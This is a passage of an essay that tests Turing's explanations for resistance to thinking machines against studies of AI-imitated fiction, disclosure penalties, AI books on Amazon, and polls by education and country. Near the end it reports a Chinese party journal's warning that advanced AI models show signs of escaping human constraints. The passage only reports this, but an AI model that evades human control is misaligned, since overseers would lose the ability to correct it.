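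They reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI passages, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human ones.

| Who judged, and on what | AI with instructions and samples only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Trained writers, on style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, on quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
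| General readers, on style | 1.06 (no clear preference) | 16.65 |

Trained writers preferred the AI passage by a small margin, choosing it about 58% of the time. The 1.87 in the first row is an odds ratio, and doesn't mean that they chose the AI passage almost twice as often as the human one. The odds of the AI passage winning were 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds of the human passage winning were 42 to 58, or 0.72. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.9.

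Before the AI was fine-tuned, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. They had not been told which passages were human, but they may have recognised the AI's style and marked it down for that. A detection program identified 97% of the AI passages, and the trained writers tended to dislike the ones it found most obviously artificial. However, the AI was detectable partly because of its clichés, which are a fault in anybody's prose. After the AI was fine-tuned, the program identified only 3% of its passages, and the trained writers slightly preferred the AI passages to the human ones. This suggests that they had disliked the earlier passages mainly for their poor quality.

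General readers preferred the AI's prose even before fine-tuning, perhaps because they wanted different things from it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that these readers often praised a passage for being easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace was famous for long sentences.

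The experiment shows that AI could write a good page in someone else's style, but not that it could write a coherent novel or develop its own style. The human writers, most of them still students, were also imitating other people, and were paid $75 a passage. On the other hand, the models dated from 2024 and were much weaker than those of 2026. Jefferson, who wanted a machine's sonnet to come from emotions it had felt, would have objected that the readers were judging only the words.

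Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the trained writers and showed them where they had preferred a machine's writing. One was "pretty horrified". Another "had always had faith" that people could tell human work from manufactured work. Some began to doubt their own judgment, and some now valued writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the result. This shift resembles the AI effect, though a writer may have valued the process all along. The writers also feared for their livelihoods, so both motives that Turing named appear in the same interviews.

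### The same words under another name

Raj, Berg and Seamans tested whether people object to AI writing because of its origin. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports their 16 experiments, with more than 27,000 people, in which the text stayed the same and only the label changed. Readers rated a text lower if they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it, mostly because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the effect. The experiments ended in June 2024, so they can't show whether people have since got used to AI writing.

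Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They showed 556 people Queneau's versions, in English translation, beside versions by GPT-4, and asked which better matched the style. Without labels, people chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped, a difference of 13.7 percentage points.

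Haverals and Martin gave 13 AI models the same test, and the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points in the same direction. A language model has no fee or reputation to protect, and presumably learned this preference from human writing. People might also pick up the preference from others, without having either of the motives Turing described.

Other experiments suggest that the label matters less than this. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story and said it was by a human, said it was by an AI, or said nothing about who wrote it. Readers guessed that the human had spent 148 minutes on it and the AI six, but they rated it only about 4% lower with the AI label than with the human one. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to detect such a small effect reliably. In a larger experiment with 654 people, Abel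 found that readers rated a story lower when it carried an AI label, but spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. This was true even of those who said they valued human writing more. If book buyers behave the same way, a law requiring labels on AI books may do little for authors' incomes.

For trained readers, then, quality explains most of the dislike in the blind test. The test cannot show how much a label would have changed their votes, but their distress afterwards suggests that they also cared who or what wrote a text.

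### What happens to sales

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, such as romances and thrillers, through an AI detector and matched the results with daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped to write them. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of the revenue around their launch, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% and earned 72.5%. But the AI-heavy books' share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

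The number of books selling each quarter grew about 19-fold over roughly three years, while revenue grew about ninefold. This comparison may exaggerate the harm to authors, because the sample starts with books published in 2023, and older titles accumulate in it as their sales fade. The researchers also made a fairer comparison that counted only each book's advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. By that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where they earned 35% more. AI had reached that genre last and was used least there.

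That is what one would expect if AI books were taking readers from human ones, but it is not proof, because readers' tastes or the number of human competitors could also have changed. Some of the books with no detected AI text may still contain it, since detectors had missed fine-tuned passages in the earlier experiment.

Publishers can still refuse a book because AI wrote it. In 2026 Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. An author who publishes directly on Amazon does not need a publisher's approval.

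### Three complaints that writers make together

Writers often combine the complaints that machines cannot write, that companies trained the machines on writers' work without paying, and that machines will take writers' jobs.

The complaint that machines cannot write is a form of denial. It was a fair criticism of the prose that trained readers rejected in the blind test, but the fine-tuned passages show that it is false as a general claim about short pieces. A writer can still hold that prose with no experience behind it isn't really literature. No blind test could settle that, because readers can't see on the page whether a text has experience behind it.

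The complaint about training is about permission and money, and it does not depend on how well the machine writes. A judge found that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books from one pirate library, and an author can object to that without having read anything its models wrote. Many authors would accept training on fair terms. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81% of 13,574 British authors would welcome a collective licence, under which one body would collect payments for all of them. These authors are asking to be paid for work they have already done, which is different from acting out of pride or fear of losing their jobs.

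The quality of AI writing matters again in the complaint about training under American copyright law, because courts deciding whether copying was fair use consider its effect on the market for the original work. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that a flood of competing AI books could count as harm, but ruled for the company because the authors suing it had not produced evidence of that harm. An author who sues on this ground has to argue that the machine writes well enough for its books to sell. Chakrabarty and his co-authors offer both their studies as evidence on this question and favour limits on training models to imitate individual authors.

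Writers who complain that machines will take their jobs need only assume that customers will accept the machines' work at its price. The novelist Tracy Chevalier compared AI novels to machine-made jumpers, which people buy because hand-knitted ones cost more. In the blind experiment, fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the trained writers would have charged $25,000, though somebody would still have to edit the machine's text into a book. So a writer who thinks publishers will settle for cheap prose can consistently believe that machines write badly and that they will take her job, but she can't also believe that nobody will ever want to read their work.

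### Were the writers wrong to worry?

The livelihood explanation fits the screenwriters well. They bargained over credit, pay and staffing, and they allowed members to use AI as long as studios could not force them to. It explains less well the novelists who objected without expecting to lose money, or the ordinary readers who have no writing jobs to lose but still rate a story lower when it is labelled as AI-written.

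By early 2024, many translators said they had lost work to AI, so the fear that Turing thought probably mistaken in 1951 was reasonable for them. The novelists who expected AI to replace them entirely had not been proved right by mid-2026, when books with no detected AI text still made up about 60% of sales in the Amazon sample. But authors can become unable to live on their earnings without being replaced, and the launch earnings of these books were falling in most genres.

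Turing was right that people would have plenty to do in keeping up with the machines. Of 385 self-published authors who kept releasing AI-heavy books after their first, 287 published more books each month than before. Eight such books under one pen name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's share. These authors kept up with the machines by using them, and their extra books gave other writers more competition.

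## What surveys show about education, country and attitudes to AI

Polls are a better guide than signed declarations about AI to whether educated people resist thinking machines more than others do, because polls include people who would never sign one. The results mostly suggest that resistance does not rise with education, since graduates use AI more than other people and are often more hopeful about it. But graduates are not clearly less worried, and pollsters have hardly tested Turing's central claim, that intellectuals are reluctant to believe a machine can think.

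### The "awesome thinking machine" of 1963

Robert S. Lee, a researcher at IBM, carried out one of the first large surveys of public attitudes to computers. In 1963, interviewers asked roughly 3,000 American adults whether they agreed with a series of statements about the machines. Lee published the results in 1970 in "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution". He used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. For example, if people who agree that computers help scientists usually also agree that computers help businesses, the method treats both answers as signs of a single attitude.

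Lee found two main attitudes. One was that the computer was a beneficial tool. The other was that it was an "awesome thinking machine", which could think as humans do and was rather frightening. The two attitudes were largely independent, so people who thought computers useful were about as likely as others to find them frightening.

In the 1963 survey, Americans with less education were more likely to see the computer as an awesome thinking machine. Turing had described much the same division on the radio in 1951, saying that ordinary listeners took the computer for a sort of brain, while most scientists scorned the idea. The educated Americans were right to doubt that the computers of 1963 could think, so pride isn't needed to explain their doubts. Lee thought the idea of a thinking machine disturbed people because it made humans seem less special, which is very close to Turing's view that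 pride was behind the resistance. But in this survey, the people who felt uneasy tended to have less schooling.

Lee's second attitude combined the belief that computers think with unease, which limits what his survey can show about either. Someone who held that belief and was delighted by it would have been hard to identify.

A later Australian survey, *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, found more concern than Lee had. Australians feared that computers would put people out of work, dehumanise them and control their lives. The article concluded that such attitudes, if common elsewhere, could stop people around the world from accepting computers. People accepted computers anyway, so widespread worry about a machine is a poor guide to whether people will use it.

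### Four different questions

Surveys about AI can measure at least four things: whether people believe it thinks, whether they worry about it, whether they use it, and whether they want limits on it. A person's answer to one of these questions may not match their answers to the others. A translator may use a chatbot every day, deny that it understands a word, fear losing her job to it, and vote for a party that promises to regulate it. Calling her "pro-AI" or "anti-AI" would be partly wrong.

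People with more education use AI more. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, in which 50% of college-educated workers used AI at work, compared with 22% of workers without a degree. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also found that use rises with each level of education. Part of this gap reflects people's jobs more than their attitudes. A roofer has fewer documents to summarise than an accountant, and so may use AI less without objecting to it.

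Worry about AI is much more evenly spread. Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation in Washington, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reports a February poll by The Economist and YouGov in which 45% of Americans expected AI to harm the economy and 17% expected it to help. Harm was the most common answer at every level of education.

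In a second poll for The Economist, which YouGov finished on 1 June, 32% of college graduates were more negative than positive about AI's effect on the economy, compared with 29% of all adults. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) describes this as a stronger sense of foreboding among graduates. But the poll covered only 1,604 people, not all of them graduates, so the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

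The best evidence on how support for limits varies with education is older. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans and found that 57% of college graduates supported the development of AI, compared with 29% of people who had not gone beyond high school. If intellectuals led the resistance, one would expect almost the reverse. Even so, 82% of all respondents agreed that AI and robots should be managed carefully, so many of the supporters also wanted some control. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

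Pollsters seldom ask whether people believe AI thinks, the attitude Turing wrote most about. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming came close in a study published in 2024. They asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and about two-thirds thought it was at least somewhat capable. People who used it more often were more inclined to think so. But having experiences is not the same as thinking, and someone might believe that a chatbot reasons well but feels nothing. Asking professors and tradespeople whether AI thinks, and explaining what "thinking" means, would test Turing's prediction far better than asking about AI's effect on jobs.

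### One survey, two answers

In a survey in the summer of 2023, Pew asked 11,201 Americans whether AI was doing more to help or to hurt in various parts of life. On most questions, college graduates were more likely than people with less education to see a benefit. For example, 46% of graduates said AI was doing more to help doctors give good care, compared with 32% of the others. But graduates were also more likely to say that AI was doing more to hurt than help people keep their personal information private (59%, compared with 50%).

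Educated people could seem to welcome AI or to distrust it, depending on whether a reporter looked only at the question about doctors or only at the one about privacy. The two answers are consistent, because a woman may believe that a program reads scans well and still not want her hospital to send her scan to a software company.

Some of the gap in both answers may exist simply because people with more education are more likely to have an opinion. Someone who chooses "not sure" isn't counted as seeing either benefit or harm. The share who are not sure can differ widely between income groups. In Pew's 2026 tables, 19% of people with lower incomes were not sure what AI would do to society over the next 20 years, compared with 8% of those with upper incomes.

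Income is only a rough substitute for education, since a plumber may earn more than a junior lecturer, but the results by income show the same pattern. Of Americans with upper incomes, 66% used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. The upper-income group was also less likely to expect AI to harm society (33% vs. 40%) or to harm them personally (24% vs. 32%). Many well-paid people work in offices, where AI can do more of the work than it can on a building site. If fear for one's livelihood depended only on how much of a job a machine could do, the upper-income group should have been more worried. They may feel safer because they have savings, or because they expect to be in charge of the machines.

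Differences by age fit the livelihood explanation better. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of the youngest adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers, many of whom have retired. People at the start of their careers have the most working years to lose. But this pattern covers a whole generation, so it has little to do with being an intellectual.

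Greater familiarity with AI has not made Americans more comfortable with it either. In research by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Turing hoped that working machines would weaken people's emotional resistance to the idea of intelligent machines. They may have done so, but these polls measure worry about AI, which has grown as the machines have improved.

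### AI experts and the public

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is. In a 2024 Pew comparison reported by The Next Web (2026), 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Pew drew its sample of just over a thousand experts from people who had written or spoken for AI conferences.

These experts think for a living, and as a group they do not resist thinking machines. But they are unusual intellectuals, because their salaries come from work on AI and its success raises their standing. Turing's two motives would push a professor of translation and a professor of machine learning in opposite directions. The comparison therefore shows that not all intellectuals resist, but it gives little evidence about those whose work AI might replace.

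Although the experts were optimistic about AI, 56% of them told Pew they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating it than that it would go too far. The figure for the public was almost the same, at 58%. About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups know the technology well, so the difference probably has more to do with where they work, or what kind of person chooses to work there, than with how much they know.

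### People who know less about AI are keener on it

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, 2025). Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

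The researchers measured what people knew with multiple-choice tests, except in the study of countries, where they used an index of AI skills, jobs and training. Their test for students had 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. The table gives the results of the first five studies as correlations, converted from the published statistics. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and −1 would mean that the less people knew, the keener they were, without exception.

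| Study | Who took part | What they were asked about | Correlation with knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 people online | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −0.32 |
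| 5 | 1,000 people online | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |

Among individuals, these links are modest at best, and the one in the fifth study is tiny. A student who got ten more answers right than another was, on average, half a point less willing to use the chatbot, on a scale from 1 (would not use it) to 5 (would hand in its work unchanged).

Tully and colleagues explain the link by how magical AI seems to people who know little about it. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour, and find this wonderful. People who know that it matches patterns in earlier jokes are less impressed, and so less eager to try it. In the fourth and fifth studies, people who scored lower on the test were more likely to call AI magical. This perception statistically accounted for only about a tenth to three tenths of the link in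 the fourth study. In the fifth, the perception and the awe it inspired accounted for half or more of the link, but the link was tiny.

In the seventh study, the researchers gave each of 1,006 people one of two sets of tasks. One set seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or humour. The other needed only abilities that people readily attribute to machines, such as logic. People who knew less about AI were again keener to let it do the first set, but people who knew more were keener to let it do the second. The explanation predicts this difference, because people aren't generally awestruck when a computer does calculations.

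Turing had noticed something similar in 1948, when he wrote that a person who has worked out the rules of a machine's behaviour is less inclined to call it intelligent. But in the fifth study, knowledgeable people rated AI as more capable than other people did, and feared its effect on humanity less. The knowledgeable people in these studies resisted AI only in being slightly less eager to use it, and pride seems an unlikely reason.

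The tests also measured something different from education. A classics professor may know less about how language models work than a school-leaver who repairs computers. In the third study, the link remained after the researchers allowed for people's general knowledge of history, biology, geography and literature.

### How far the finding holds

Downes, in *AI Is for the Ignorant*, objects that everything depends on how one defines AI literacy. The tests partly support this objection. They include questions on good practice and regulation, so a person can score well by knowing what goes wrong with AI, which is also a reason to be careful with it. A test of how to get good results from a chatbot might well have favoured its keenest users.

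Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the data from the third study. He first reproduced the original result, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps).

The link was strong for those four tools. His model put the chance that a person had never used a given one at about 50% for people with very low scores and 82% for people with very high ones. For writing assistants, the chance rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could have been luck. After he adjusted for the same personal characteristics as the original researchers, the link for writing assistants became statistically significant but was still weaker than for the other tools. The third study is therefore better evidence for the claim that people who know less about AI try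 more kinds of AI product than for the claim that they use chatbots more.

Another possible explanation is that some people who take paid online surveys don't read the questions. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will also claim, on average, to use every tool fairly often. Most attentive people had never used the four less common tools, so careless answers would make low scorers look like keener users of those tools. The distortion would be much smaller for writing assistants, which about two-thirds of people had used. Careless answers might even produce the reversal in the seventh study, because attentive people probably preferred humans for jokes and computers for sums, while random clicking gives a result near the middle for both.

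Some of the evidence goes against this. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, and they tended to score lower on the test, but the result was still significant when the researchers excluded them. Such checks don't catch everyone, however, and five of the seven studies used paid online panels. The seventh study would be worth repeating face to face.

### Societies that prize learning

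If intellectuals resist thinking machines because they value thought, societies that value learning might resist them too. Cave argues that intelligence confers rank in the West, which suggests also testing whether societies that rank people by intelligence resist the machines. Imperial China is an even clearer example of such a society, because it chose its officials by written examination for centuries. South Korea still takes examinations so seriously that it stops aircraft from taking off and landing during the listening section of the university entrance test.

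South Korea is one of the countries least worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers a survey of 25 countries in early 2025. New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives Pew's figures for people who were more concerned than excited about AI: 50% in the United States, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. The share was about four in ten in Britain, about a third in France and a little over a quarter in Japan. School-leavers in France have to write philosophy essays, and intellectuals get an unusual amount of airtime there, but the French were less worried than the Americans.

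Few South Koreans were enthusiasts, though. Most (61%) were equally concerned and excited, as were 55% of Japanese people. No more than 30% of people in any country were mainly excited, according to Futurism. The South Korean government responded to AlphaGo's victory in 2016 by spending heavily on AI, and people who grew up with that policy may regard the technology as both a threat and a national duty.

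Pew did not survey China, but the public relations firm Edelman did in the autumn of 2025. China, which has the longest history of choosing officials by examination, was among the countries keenest on AI. Edelman found that 54% of people there embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it. In the United States, 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it.

The market research company Ipsos asks people in separate questions whether products that use AI make them nervous or excited, so the same person can say yes to both. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited, according to *The British reserve*. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), also by Ipsos, places the United States with Britain, Canada and Australia in a group of English-speaking countries that are more nervous than others. Americans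 were the most likely of all to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. These four countries don't seem to revere learning more than China and South Korea do.

### Why schooling seems to matter between countries

One set of figures does link schooling with resistance. In the first of Tully's studies, which used Ipsos data from 2021, each doubling of a country's score for AI skills went with a fall of about six percentage points in the share of people who agreed with favourable statements about AI. In an analysis that also allowed for each country's income, life expectancy and schooling, an extra year of schooling went with a further fall of about four points.

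Within countries, by contrast, Pew found that more educated adults were more likely to be excited about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, similarly reports lower enthusiasm among people with less education.

Both results can be true. Suppose that in one country 40% of graduates and 30% of other people welcome AI, and in a poorer country 80% of graduates and 70% of others do. Graduates are keener in both countries, but if the first has a larger share of graduates, the country with more schooling will be much less keen overall. Assuming that a pattern among countries also holds among individuals is called the ecological fallacy, and here it would wrongly suggest that graduates are less keen than other people. Something else about countries with long schooling must make their people cautious.

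### Growth, government and who gets asked

Economic growth is a plausible explanation for the differences between countries, but the one direct test gives it little support. A sixty-year-old in China or Korea has seen machines arrive together with better housing, food and pay, and has some reason to expect more of the same, while a sixty-year-old in Britain has lived through factory closures and, since 2008, very slow wage growth. When Tully and colleagues added countries' growth rates to their analysis, growth made no clear difference. But they had only 27 countries, and a single growth rate may not capture what people remember of the past forty years, so the question remains open.

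Trust in government could also matter, since people may worry less about a powerful technology if they expect somebody to control it. When Pew Research Center asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 89% in India did, compared with only 44% in the United States. But South Korea does not fit this explanation well. Its people were the least worried in the survey, though they had little reason to feel confident in their government. The president had declared martial law in December 2024, parliament had impeached him, and the constitutional court removed him in April 2025, while the survey was under way.

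Trust in AI is hard to measure in China. The government promotes AI as a national goal, and people who dislike it may be unwilling to say so in a survey. However, Chinese people also use AI widely in daily life, so at least some of their enthusiasm is probably sincere.

Some of the difference between countries may come from who is surveyed. Ipsos surveys people online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as China and India are more urban, more educated and better off than the general population. Such people tend to be keener on AI, so Ipsos's figures for those countries are probably too favourable. Pew avoids much of this problem by questioning a cross-section of the public, face to face in India and by telephone in Japan, South Korea, France and Britain.

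Another problem with representative surveys is that many respondents have barely heard of AI. Only 14% of Indians told Pew that they had heard a lot about it, compared with about half of people in Japan, Germany and France. A farmer who has never used a chatbot is unlikely to say he is worried about one. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of its annual report on AI, shows that nervousness rose faster in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. India's low figure for worry may therefore partly reflect how little experience its people have had with AI so far.

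Culture may explain the remaining differences between countries, but cultural explanations are easy to invent after the fact. Koreans are among the least worried about AI, and someone could say that their respect for scholars makes them eager to master a new subject. If they had been among the most worried, someone would have cited the same respect as the reason, so it doesn't explain either result.

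### Is Japan unusually fond of robots?

The best-known cultural explanation concerns Japan. Writers often say that the Japanese love robots while Westerners fear them. They point to Shinto, in which objects can have spirits, and argue that someone who believes a rock may have a spirit will not be shocked by a machine with a mind. They also contrast Astro Boy, the kindly robot hero of a comic that began in 1952, with Frankenstein's monster, which Westerners grew up with.

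Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested the stereotype that the Japanese love robots in a 2007 study. They gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, such as unease at the idea of robots with emotions. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive of all. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and admirers of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the results don't represent whole countries. But if the stereotype were true, the Japanese should have been more positive than the Americans, especially in a group like this.

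In a 2009 study, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese university and an American one. The Japanese academics had much more experience of robots. To get past polite answers, the researchers also timed how quickly people sorted words and pictures into pairs, assuming that people are faster at pairing things they already associate. Both groups were faster to pair pleasant words with humans and weapons with robots. The researchers concluded that history, economics and government policy probably explain Japan's many robots better than any special affection for them does.

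Recent polls support this. In the Stanford report, which uses Ipsos data, Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement with nearly all the statements about AI, including both that AI is exciting and that it makes people nervous. This may be partly because Japanese respondents tend to avoid strong agreement with any survey statement. The Japanese are calmer about AI than Americans are, but much of that calm looks like indifference rather than fondness.

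### A warning in a Chinese party journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warns that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

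The essay's tone is very different from Chinese public opinion in polls. This may mean that people close to power in China are more worried than the public, which would be the kind of gap between intellectuals and others that Turing had in mind, though a single essay can't establish this. Party journals often publish articles to prepare readers for a policy, and China was speeding up its AI legislation that month. The essay also supports China's case for a say in international rules. Edelman's poll was a year older, and public opinion may have changed by the time the essay appeared.

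If the essay does reflect the fears of China's elite, they take machine intelligence very seriously rather than denying that machines can think, because they believe it might escape control. In 1952, by contrast, the official Soviet press treated talk of thinking machines as a capitalist fraud.

### The missing question

None of these surveys measures how highly a person values intelligence, which Turing's pride explanation depends on. Researchers use education instead because every pollster asks about it, but it's a poor substitute. A bus driver who plays chess every evening may value cleverness more than a nurse with a master's degree does. Graduates also differ from other people in income, age, politics and how often they use AI at work, so any of these could explain a gap between the two groups.

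In a better survey, researchers would first ask people to divide a hundred points among the qualities that make human beings valuable, such as intelligence, kindness, courage and humour. They would have to ask this before mentioning AI, because Santoro and Monin found that reading about AI changes which qualities people consider essential to being human. They would then ask separately whether people believe AI can think, worry about it, use it and want the law to limit it. The researchers could then compare people with similar jobs, incomes and knowledge of AI.

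If Turing was right about pride, people who gave more points to intelligence should be more reluctant to say a machine can think. His explanation also implies that a bus driver who gave intelligence seventy points would resist the idea about as much as a professor who did the same.
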